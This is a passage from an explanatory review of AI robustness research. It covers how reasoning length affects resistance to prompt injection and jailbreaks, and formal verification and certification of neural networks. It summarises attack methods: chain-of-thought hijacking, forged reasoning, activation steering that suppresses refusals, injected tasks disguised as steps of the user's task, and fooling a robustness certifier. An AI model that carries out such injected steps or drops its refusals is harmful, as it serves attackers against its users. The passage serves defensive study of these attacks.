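The RICH paper is harder to reconcile with the soft-token results. Soft tokens are about as unlike training data as an input can be, yet more reasoning helped o1 resist them in nearly every task. The results probably differ because the attacks affected different parts of the input. In the mathematical tasks, the attacker controlled only a marked block, and the problem and the rule about ignoring the block were outside it and intact. Altering a photograph, however, damages the evidence the model has to judge.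 Reasoning can help a model disregard a bad part of its input, but it can't recover information the model never took in. Adversarial training of the image network helps because it lets the model take in more of that information.

Extra reasoning should therefore help when a clear rule settles the case, the model can still read what it needs, the attacker can't control the reasoning, and nothing harmful can get out before the final answer.

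### Attacks on the reasoning itself

Zaremba and colleagues found an attack that made models easier to fool by making them reason less. It worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. A developer can watch for unusually short reasoning, but at all but the lowest effort setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. Some of those cases may have been harder problems, but the team also saw models get stuck in unproductive loops.

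Later attackers caused such diversions on purpose. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) distracted models with long stretches of harmless reasoning and reported attack success rates of 94% to 100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Grok 3 Mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. In open-weight models, they found that the internal signal associated with refusal weakened as the reasoning grew longer.

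Attackers can also forge reasoning. In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026), planted reasoning had almost no effect by itself on three frontier models, but it raised the success rate of another manipulation to as much as 99%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly immune. The attacks in *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) imitated the target model's style of reasoning and diverted open-weight agents in up to 50% of attempts, while similar ordinary injections never worked.

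An attacker with white-box access can directly alter a model's internal activity. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, did this to stop an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from refusing. The change reversed 39% of refusals when the model kept its original reasoning and 70% when they removed it, so the reasoning was helping the model refuse. But when the model wrote new reasoning under the same interference, 94% of refusals were reversed. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) likewise reports that two small reasoning models were less resistant to this kind of attack than 12 defended models without reasoning training, though its scores also rise when a model's answers are more useful.

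### Reasoning effort in newer models

*Climbing the Hill* tests this question directly on a 2026 model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. The researchers ran the same trained attacker against the model at three reasoning effort settings, using AgentDyn, a set of 560 prompt injection cases involving shopping, software projects and daily life.

| Reasoning effort | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
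|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

More reasoning effort made the model only slightly more robust, and on the software tasks the attack's success rate per attempt was highest at the highest effort setting. The choice of model mattered much more. The same attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, another model in the same family, in 93.8% of cases within ten attempts at medium effort. The test may overstate robustness at the high setting, because the attacker had trained against medium effort and could not adapt.

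*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker evidence from 19 models working at the command line. Models that took more steps on ordinary tasks were compromised more often (correlation about 0.50), but a given model was no more or less likely to be compromised on its longer runs. The number of steps is also not the same as the amount of reasoning.

More reasoning had only a small effect on GPT-5.6-Terra, but in OpenAI's 2025 web page test it usually stopped the attack completely. The attack in that test was an open demand for an irrelevant word. The newer attacker had learned to present its own task as a step in the user's task, the same method that beat Prompt Sandwiching. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5 often accepted such steps and still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. A model can reason carefully about a plausible list of steps and still carry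 them all out, because the wording doesn't show who added the first one.

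## What can formal verification prove about a neural network?

Formal verification has to cover every input in a region, not just the ones that an attacker has tried. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the problem as

$$\forall x \in X:\ \psi(f(x))$$

where *f* is the network, *X* is the region and ψ is the property. In practice, a verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in *X* for which ψ is false. If it finds one, the property is false. If it shows that none exists, the property is proved.

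For a CIFAR-10 photograph and the usual limit of 8/255, *X* is the set of all permitted alterations and ψ is the property that the label stays correct. Each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to 17 settings, so there are too many possible pictures to test one by one (the number has more than 3,700 digits).

The property to be proved must also be stated exactly. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is extremely hard to write down when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need a network. Researchers therefore prove narrower properties, such as that small changes to an input don't alter its label, or that a lending decision doesn't depend on a sensitive fact about the applicant.

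### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers alone and replace negative ones with zero. Take a network with two of them,

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

and the property that *y* is at most 1.5. At least one of the units is always zero, so *y* is just the size of *x* without its sign. It never exceeds 1, and the property is true. A verifier needs a method that also works when nobody can see the answer.

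The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value each unit can take. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum at 2, which is above 1.5, and the proof fails. The bound is too loose because interval arithmetic treats the units as independent, when in fact both depend on the same *x* and can't reach 1 together.

A better method keeps track of *x* by drawing straight lines above and below each unit. If a unit's input *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, then

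$$\lambda z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. Here the upper lines are (*x* + 1)/2 for the first unit and (1 − *x*)/2 for the second. When we add them, *x* cancels and the total is 1, which proves the property.

Splitting the region at *x* = 0 also works, even with intervals. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the second unit is zero and the first is at most 1. If *x* is between −1 and 0, the roles are reversed. Either way *y* is at most 1.

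Interval and line methods are both forms of bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits through the network layer by layer. The best-known line method, CROWN, works backwards from the output to express the final bound as a linear function of the original input. α-CROWN refines this by adjusting the slopes λ to tighten the bound as much as it can.

### Sound and complete verifiers

All of these methods are sound, meaning they never verify a false property. Bound propagation alone is not complete, because it may end without a verdict. Suppose the property had been that *y* is at most 0.9, which is false because *x* = 1 gives *y* = 1. An upper bound of 1 or 2 doesn't show whether the property is false or the bound is loose.

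A complete verifier always reaches a verdict if it has enough time. Most of them use branch and bound:

1. Calculate bounds for the region. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, choose a unit whose input could be positive or negative, and treat the two possibilities as separate cases. In each case the unit is exactly linear, so the bounds get tighter.
3. Repeat for each case. Discard cases in which the bounds prove the property, and stop if a counterexample turns up.

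With *k* undecided units there can be up to 2^*k* cases, so thirty undecided units can produce more than a billion. The small network has two undecided units and therefore four cases, although two of them occur only at *x* = 0.

Good bounds can eliminate huge groups of cases at once. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units, which allow up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a competition in which three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with under two minutes for each. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program using CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, proved only 54 properties.

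### Why no method works quickly on every network

In their 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex, Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Answers to NP-complete problems are easy to check but may be very hard to find. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves all of them quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT puzzle has variables that can be true (1) or false (0) and a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". The task is to find values that make every clause true.

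A network can encode such a puzzle. The clause above is false only when *a* and *b* are 0 and *c* is 1. ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) equals 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination of 0s and 1s, so the sum of one such unit per clause is zero only if all the clauses are true. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network can also add up *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) over all the variables. Each of these terms is zero when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Suppose a verifier has to check that no input makes both totals zero. The counterexamples are the solutions to the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

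The competition includes 100 networks of this type, half with a solution and half without. They are included to catch faulty verifiers, whose results can be checked against answers known in advance.

NP-completeness describes the hardest networks to verify, and trained networks may be much easier. Networks that compute the same function can also differ in difficulty. A tool called Relusplitter makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it to have more undecided units while keeping its outputs the same.

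### What verifiers settled in 2026

VNN-COMP has grown quickly. In 2025, seven programs competed on 16 main sets of problems and 9 additional ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, 13 programs competed on 24 main sets and 6 additional ones.

α,β-CROWN, which combines the line methods with branch and bound on a graphics processor, has won every year since 2021. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems in 2026, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code.

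A success rate of 94% partly reflects which problems people chose to enter. These are the best results by a single program on some of them:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Turn advice meets one of ten conditions | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft part wear | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Predicted lifetime responds sensibly to sensor changes | 62 of 62 |
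| Generated road scenes | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | A generated picture shows a vehicle at the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes don't alter the label | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The road-scene networks have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, and a verifier can divide a five-dimensional region into small pieces. A photograph has far too many dimensions for that, so the verifier has to split on units inside the network. The CIFAR-100 set is also harder than an average sample of photographs because it excludes the cases that CROWN alone could prove.

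The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. Its 18 properties covered changes ranging from a single pixel to every value in the image. A proof that covers changes to only one pixel is much less useful against an attacker who can change them all.

Other properties concerned limits on a power grid, the stability of a drone's controller and robustness to tiny camera movements. The closest to language was safeNLP, which deals with questions such as whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, then a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters assigns that list to a category. The verifier draws a box around the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence and checks that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model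 or any rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

### What more graphics processors add

Verifying a neural network takes far more memory than running it, and the verifier α,β-CROWN normally has to do its work on a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split that work across two GPUs, using two methods developed for training large models.

The first splits both the weights and the calculation. On a very wide network with one hidden layer, it cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per processor. In deeper networks, the implementation uses interval arithmetic for some units to avoid constant communication between processors. The resulting bounds were still sound, but they were off by as much as 792 on a six-layer network, compared with less than a millionth on a two-layer one.

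The second method splits only the stored weights and reassembles each layer when the calculation reaches it. Its bounds are identical to those from a single processor, and it reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. But this reduction was for bound propagation alone. In branch and bound, the verifier keeps a separate set of adjustable slopes for every unit in every case it is checking. One small network had 1.5 megabytes of weights and about 1.5 gigabytes of slopes, so splitting the weights saved no memory.

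Vorobyov and Ilyushin also used the second method to prove a property of the larger CIFAR-100 network from the 2024 competition. The proof needed no branching, and each of the two processors used slightly more memory than one processor did alone. They name finding a good way to divide the slopes among processors as the next step. Without one, adding processors will not help with complete verification of such networks.

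### Attention and softmax

Modern language models, and many image models, are transformers. A transformer uses attention, which decides how much each part of the input should influence each other part. It first multiplies lists of numbers together to get scores, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 with the softmax function:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(s)_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

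Multiplying two numbers that both depend on the input is one source of loose bounds. If both equal *x*, and *x* lies between −1 and 1, their product is *x*², which lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two numbers as independent, so it gives a range of −1 to 1.

Softmax has the same problem in a worse form, since every output depends on every score. With two scores, each between −1 and 1, the largest possible weight is *e*/(*e* + *e*⁻¹), or about 0.88. If a verifier bounds the numerator and denominator separately, its upper bound is *e*/(2*e*⁻¹), or about 3.7, although no weight can exceed 1. Better methods avoid this mistake but still have to enclose a curved function between simpler ones.

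Splitting also helps less with softmax and multiplication than with ReLU. A ReLU unit is exactly linear on each side of zero, so splitting it into two cases removes all the error. Softmax and multiplication are curved everywhere, so splitting only reduces the error.

The transformers in the 2026 competition have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team supplied them and simplified their design to make verification easier. Each pixel value may change by at most 1/255 of its range, and the networks classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. An 8-billion-parameter language model is about 100,000 times larger, so any guarantee for a model that size has to come from a different kind of argument.

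*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that the verifier Marabou could approve false properties of even these small transformers. Marabou passed the problem to a general-purpose optimiser, which sometimes returned the result that no counterexample existed where one was expected.

### Training a network so that proofs succeed

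A developer can make verification easier by training the network for it. Certified training reduces an upper limit on the loss, usually calculated with intervals. The method behind six networks in the 2026 competition combines this with adversarial training:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}$$

where α sets how much the provable limit counts. Kaulen, who supplied the networks, then ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test pictures per network. The results for CIFAR-10 were as follows.

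| Limit on changes | Network | Correct on unaltered pictures | Proved correct under any allowed change | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

When an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, the best proven result is a network that is right on 35.5% of pictures. The best network from adversarial training is right on about 74% under every attack tried so far. Weak proof methods explain little of that gap, because the verifier was inconclusive on only 1.3% of pictures for the first network. The network that is easy to verify really is less robust, and it also gets many more unaltered pictures wrong. Developers have to choose between a network that does well against known attacks and a worse one that comes with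 proofs.

At 2/255, the verifier matters more. Fewer pictures are proven safe for the wide network than for the standard one, but if all its undecided cases were safe, the wide network would score almost 75%, compared with less than 73% for the standard network. Kaulen argues that slow verification is therefore becoming a bottleneck for certified training. He put 60 of these problems into the competition, many chosen because they were slow to solve, and the best program settled 38.

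In theory, for any neural network there is another that behaves almost the same and for which interval proofs succeed. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes this result but adds that the construction is probably exponential in size. It is therefore not a practical way to avoid the loss of accuracy.

### Certificates from Lipschitz constants

Branch and bound starts again for every picture. A Lipschitz certifier instead does most of its work once, by calculating how quickly the network's outputs can change. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, explain the method. For two classes *i* and *j*, let *L*<sub>ij</sub> be an upper limit on how much the difference between their scores can change per unit of change in the input. If class *j* has the highest score, no change of Euclidean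 length up to ε can alter the answer as long as

$$f_j(x) - f_i(x) > \varepsilon L_{ij} \quad \text{for every other class } i$$

If *j* leads by 3 and the limit is 2, the answer is safe against any change shorter than 1.5.

The certifier calculates its limit by multiplying together the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input. In the two-unit network above, each of the two layers can stretch its input by a factor of √2, which gives a limit of 2. The true figure is 1, because *y* never changes faster than *x*. The calculation gives too high a limit because, like the failed interval proof, it ignores the fact that the two units are never active together. Such errors multiply over many layers, so the method works best on networks trained to have small constants, an approach that Tobler and colleagues take from Leino and colleagues.

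### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does not require analysing the network's internals, so it can handle much larger networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the method its standard form in 2019. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy, and takes the most common answer. The certificate applies to this smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

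Let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and let *p* be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. With two classes, no change of Euclidean length less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33 and *R* is about 1.16.

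The formula holds because altering the input only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the shifted cloud overlaps with the original. In the worst case, the boundary between the two answers is flat and perpendicular to the shift. Moving the cloud a distance *r* towards the boundary then lowers the winning answer's probability from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ), which reaches one half when *r* = *R*.

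Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates it from samples and accepts a small chance of error. If all *n* noisy copies get the same answer and the accepted chance of error is 0.1%, then *p* is at least 0.001^(1/*n*). With σ = 0.5, this gives:

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | *p* is at least | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 688 | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 6,905 | 0.999 | 1.55 |
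| 69,075 | 0.9999 | 1.86 |

For a single picture, each further increase in the certified radius takes ten times as many runs of the network. It takes even more if some copies of the picture get a different answer.

More noise gives a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.5 hides most of the fine detail in a photograph. The network has to classify these noisy copies correctly, so the smoothed classifier is usually less accurate on clean pictures than an ordinary network.

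This is worse for large pictures if the attacker can change every value slightly. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255 gives a change of Euclidean length 1.74, which a radius of 1.16 doesn't cover. For the 150,528 values that VGG-16 takes, the length is 12.2. Even with 69,075 unanimous copies, a certificate that large would need σ above 3, more than three times the range from black to white. Smoothing scales to large networks, but it cannot give a useful certificate against this kind of attack on large pictures.

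### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is rounded away. Subtracting first gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines. A property proved for the exact network may therefore not hold when the network runs on a real machine.

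This has led to conflicting results in the competition. Until 2026, a counterexample's input could exceed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one program could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Now the input must obey the limits exactly, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of standard software. If the output breaks the property only when a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is allowed, the program still gets its points, but the result can't be used to penalise a rival's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that no verdict in such borderline cases holds for every implementation.

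An attacker can exploit rounding and programming errors in a certifier. Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the Lipschitz certifier by Leino and colleagues. One bug made it calculate Lipschitz constants that were far too small for networks with certain unusual weights. Another made it certify any output in which all classes had the same score. The third flaw was a rounding error that turned some constants into zero.

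To test the first flaw, they rescaled the weights of an ordinary digit classifier in a way that hardly affected its behaviour. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust to changes of length up to 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images. Someone could publish such a network online, and users who checked it with this certifier would believe it was robust.

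Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with tools for proving that code meets its specification. It calculates with exact fractions and uses a method whose limits are never too low. They acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover some rounding problems. A proof about the weights also doesn't cover hidden behaviour that a compiler might add when translating the network for a particular chip.

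Errors are still common in verifiers. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one. A newcomer, Agate, had 955, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. These counts probably miss some false proofs, because the organisers usually notice a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample. One set of problems therefore contains planted counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary attacks.

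A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists currently has to be taken on trust. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require each such claim to come with a written proof that a separate program could check.

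## Can any guarantee be given for a large language model?

The largest transformers in the 2026 verification competition had 76,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. Size is only part of the difficulty of proving a guarantee for a large language model. The proof has to cover every prompt without testing each one, which is a computational problem. It also needs an exact statement of what the model must never do, which faster computers will not provide. Nobody has written such a statement for most of the behaviors that worry developers.

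### More prompts than anyone can check

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. A computer that had checked a trillion prompts a second since the universe began would have covered about 4 × 10²⁹ of them.

A cleverer choice of prompts doesn't help a verifier that has only black-box access. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) state the limit as follows. If *D* is the set of prompts that the guarantee should cover, a sound black-box verifier needs, in the worst case,

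$$\Omega(|D|)$$

queries, meaning a number at least proportional to the size of *D*. They give no proof, but a short argument shows why. Suppose a verifier approves a model after leaving one prompt untried. Another model could give the same answers to everything the verifier tried and a forbidden answer to the remaining prompt. The verifier cannot tell the two models apart, so it would approve the bad one too, and it is not sound. Picking prompts at random changes little, since a verifier that tries a tenth of the prompts has a 10% chance of finding a single bad one.

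The limit does not apply to a verifier with access to the weights. A CIFAR-10 photograph has far more than 10¹⁰⁰ permitted alterations, yet bound propagation can rule out errors across whole regions of them at once. For a large language model, however, the bounds become too loose and the calculation too large.

A developer can also settle for a statistical claim. If three million randomly drawn prompts produce no failure, then with 95% confidence the failure rate on prompts drawn the same way is below one in a million. This bound doesn't apply to an attacker's prompts, because they aren't drawn at random.

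### Verifying a simpler model instead

Agarwal and colleagues propose to extract a simpler model from the transformer and verify that. The simpler model is a weighted automaton, which gives every string of tokens *w*₁…*w*ₙ a number, such as a probability:

$$f(w) = \nu^{\top} M_{w_1} M_{w_2} \cdots M_{w_n} \tau$$

Each token has its own *r* × *r* matrix *M*, where *r* is the number of states, and ν and τ are fixed lists of *r* numbers. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for comparing such automata and checking their properties.

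Attention computes a weighted average over the tokens so far, so the team first rewrite a one-layer transformer as a network that reads one token at a time and keeps running totals for that average. They then build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending. Each cell holds the model's output on that beginning joined to that ending. If *r* rows are enough to construct all the others, an automaton with *r* states matches the model exactly on strings up to a chosen length. Otherwise, the method keeps the *r* strongest patterns in the table, and the limit on the error grows in proportion to what the method leaves out.

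The table is far too big. To cover strings of up to two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, it needs about 10 billion rows and 10 billion columns. Filling it means running the model on about 10²⁰ strings of up to four tokens. Checking every string of one or two tokens directly would take only about 10 billion runs, so the method currently takes more computation than the exhaustive check it is supposed to replace. Agarwal and colleagues suggest sampling parts of the table but haven't yet run the method on a real model.

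Even if someone did extract an automaton, a proof about it would apply to the original model only as far as the two agree. For example, if their outputs never differ by more than 0.1 on strings up to the chosen length, a proof that the automaton's output stays below 0.4 shows that the model's output stays below 0.5, but only for those strings.

The paper also describes a test that compares samples of a model's output with an automaton, without access to the model's weights. The distance between the model and the automaton is the sum of the differences in the probabilities they give each string. If that distance is at most 0.01 and the automaton never produces a forbidden string, the model produces one at most 0.5% of the time, or up to 5,000 times in a million outputs. The number of samples needed grows almost as fast as the number of possible strings. As stated, the theorem requires the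 test to distinguish a distance just under the threshold from one just over it. No fixed number of samples can do this, so the theorem probably needs correcting.

### The missing definition of "harmful"

Even with unlimited computation, a verifier would have no property to check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on the person who follows it. A dose of medicine that helps an adult may injure a child, so a definition of harm based on outcomes needs a detailed description of the world.

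One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful. That needs a reliable way to read a model's beliefs from its weights or behaviour, and nobody has one. Under either definition, people would disagree in borderline cases about whether someone has come to harm.

A developer could also define a harmful answer as one that a second model, a classifier, flags. This definition is exact, but a proof about the classifier's outputs would inherit all its mistakes, and automated judges make many. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 (none) to 7 (everything that people might want, in every context). They place a rule written in ordinary language and interpreted by a black-box AI system at level 2.

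The guarantees that researchers have produced for language models cover narrower properties and leave this question unanswered. Researchers have proved, for example, that a label stays the same, or that a filter which catches one version of a request also catches another.

### Certificates for changed and added words

The certificates most similar to those for images are for classifiers that sort text, for example into positive and negative reviews. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, cite a method by Ye and colleagues that protects a classifier against an attacker who swaps words for synonyms from a fixed list. Such a certificate can cover a great many inputs, since a sentence of 20 words with five synonyms for each has 6²⁰ versions, or nearly 4 million billion. But someone has to write the list, and the certificate doesn't cover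 words that aren't on it.

It is also of little use against jailbreaks. A spammer or a jailbreaker has no need to preserve the wording, and the text that an attacker adds can be longer than the request itself. Kumar and colleagues therefore designed a certificate for added text, called erase-and-check. It needs a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe, and it works like this when the attacker can add up to *d* tokens at the end:

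1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to *d*.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

If an attacker takes a harmful request *P* and adds a string α of at most *d* tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly *P*. So if the filter flags *P*, the procedure must reject *P* + α, whatever α is. Over any set of harmful requests,

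$$\text{share of } P+\alpha \text{ rejected} \;\ge\; \text{share of } P \text{ flagged by the filter}, \qquad |\alpha| \le d$$

Researchers can therefore work out the guarantee without running any attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, the guarantee was 92% on 520 harmful requests from a standard set. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that the team trained as a filter, it was 100% on 120 requests. These models are old, but the argument holds for any filter.

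The guarantee was valuable because, without the erasing, a gradient attack that added only 12 tokens cut the DistilBERT filter's detection rate from 100% to 0%.

The number of versions the filter has to check depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. The following numbers are for a 100-token prompt that may include up to 20 added tokens.

| Where the added tokens can be | Versions to check |
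|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | About 1,800 |
| Scattered through the prompt | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

In the team's tests with added tokens scattered through the prompt, the DistilBERT version took 0.32 seconds per prompt to cover two added tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six.

The procedure can also reject harmless prompts, because erasing words can change what a question means. "How can I get rid of my husband's snoring?" sounds alarming without its ending. In tests that erased up to 20 tokens from the end, the procedure still passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. The certificate doesn't cover these measured rates, so a filter that rejected every prompt would still get a perfect certificate.

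The bigger weakness is that the proof covers only attacks that add a limited number of tokens to a request the filter already detects. It doesn't cover a reworded request, a request split over several messages, or one wrapped in a 300-word story. Kumar and colleagues were responding to the attacks of 2023, which added strings of gibberish. The adaptive attacks that later broke a dozen defences mostly used fluent text.

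### Estimates for random changes

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, estimate how often a random change to the input alters a classifier's answer, rather than proving that it never does. Their method, RoMA, needs only black-box access to the model. It generates up to 1,000 versions of a sentence by replacing words with similar ones, then records the model's confidence in its second choice for each version. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a standard transformation, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often the second choice would become the model's answer.

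On small networks where an exact count was possible, the estimates were within about one percentage point of the exact figure. The team then tested two film-review classifiers based on BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. The better one kept the right answer for 97.18% of the reworded sentences, and 94.61% of the time when the team tried every possible one-letter typing error.

The scores followed a bell curve for only 82% of sentences with one version of the model and 75% with the other, and the mathematics behind the estimate doesn't apply to the rest. A company could in principle run the method on each input as it arrives and refuse to act on fragile answers, but it would have to run the model up to 1,000 times per answer. Levy and colleagues also tested only classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels instead of writing text.

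This is average-case robustness, so it is more relevant to typing errors than to attackers. If 3% of the rewordings of a sentence fool the model, an attacker who tries them at random will need about 33 attempts on average to find one that works.

### Proofs that use a model's inner workings

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN use a network's weights but no explanation of the algorithm the network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that algorithm from the weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding the algorithm would make proofs shorter.

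They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and give the largest. The design they describe has about 8,300 parameters. There are only 64⁴, or 16.8 million, possible inputs, so they could also test every one. On average, the models got 99.92% right.

The models learned a simple method. They give more attention to larger numbers, and each step up in size makes a number's share of the attention about 3.4 times larger. They then copy whatever they are attending to, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

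The team wrote 102 kinds of proof, which relied on this account to varying degrees. Each gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy over all possible inputs, whereas a robustness certificate for an image covers only inputs close to that image.

| Proof | Computation (FLOPs) | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
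| Use the full account of attention and copying | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The middle proof works because this kind of model must get a sequence right if it gets certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers right. It takes about four million times less computation than trying every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The shortest proofs replace parts of the model with simplified versions and assume the worst case for the resulting error, so they work better when the simplification is more accurate. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely.

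*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends grading explanations of neural networks by whether they produce a short proof with a tight bound, because a false explanation can sound convincing but won't produce such a proof.

One dominant pattern accounted for nearly all of the attention calculation and was about 620 times stronger than the next, but the small remainders stopped the team from going further. The calculation multiplies several matrices together. When the team simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the remainders combined in the worst possible way, the limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and so too loose to prove anything. The remainders mostly cancel out, but the team couldn't explain why, so they couldn't use this in a proof.

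This model had only one layer. If the worst-case error merely doubled at each layer, 30 layers would multiply it by about a billion. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to accept arguments about how such errors typically behave, which would no longer be proofs. Their task, finding the largest of four numbers, was also unusually easy to specify because everyone agrees on the correct answer.

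### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more ambitious plan, which they call guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple worked at ARIA, the British research funding agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme. Their plan is based on the claim that testing can't give enough confidence in a powerful system. They point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though OpenAI and outside testers had examined it for months.

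A guarantee would have three parts, and it fails if any one of them does.

**A world model** predicts the effects of each action the AI system might take. It could be a simulator learned from data, a set of cause-and-effect models that experts have checked, or, most ambitiously, a model proved to agree with the laws of physics. It must cover every future effect that matters for safety, and where its predictions are uncertain, they should overstate the risk rather than understate it.

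**A specification** defines which of those effects are acceptable. Engineers already write specifications for limited purposes, such as preventing a robot from hitting anything. For broader specifications, the team suggest building definitions from smaller parts that people can check, or using neural networks to define individual concepts within a logical formula.

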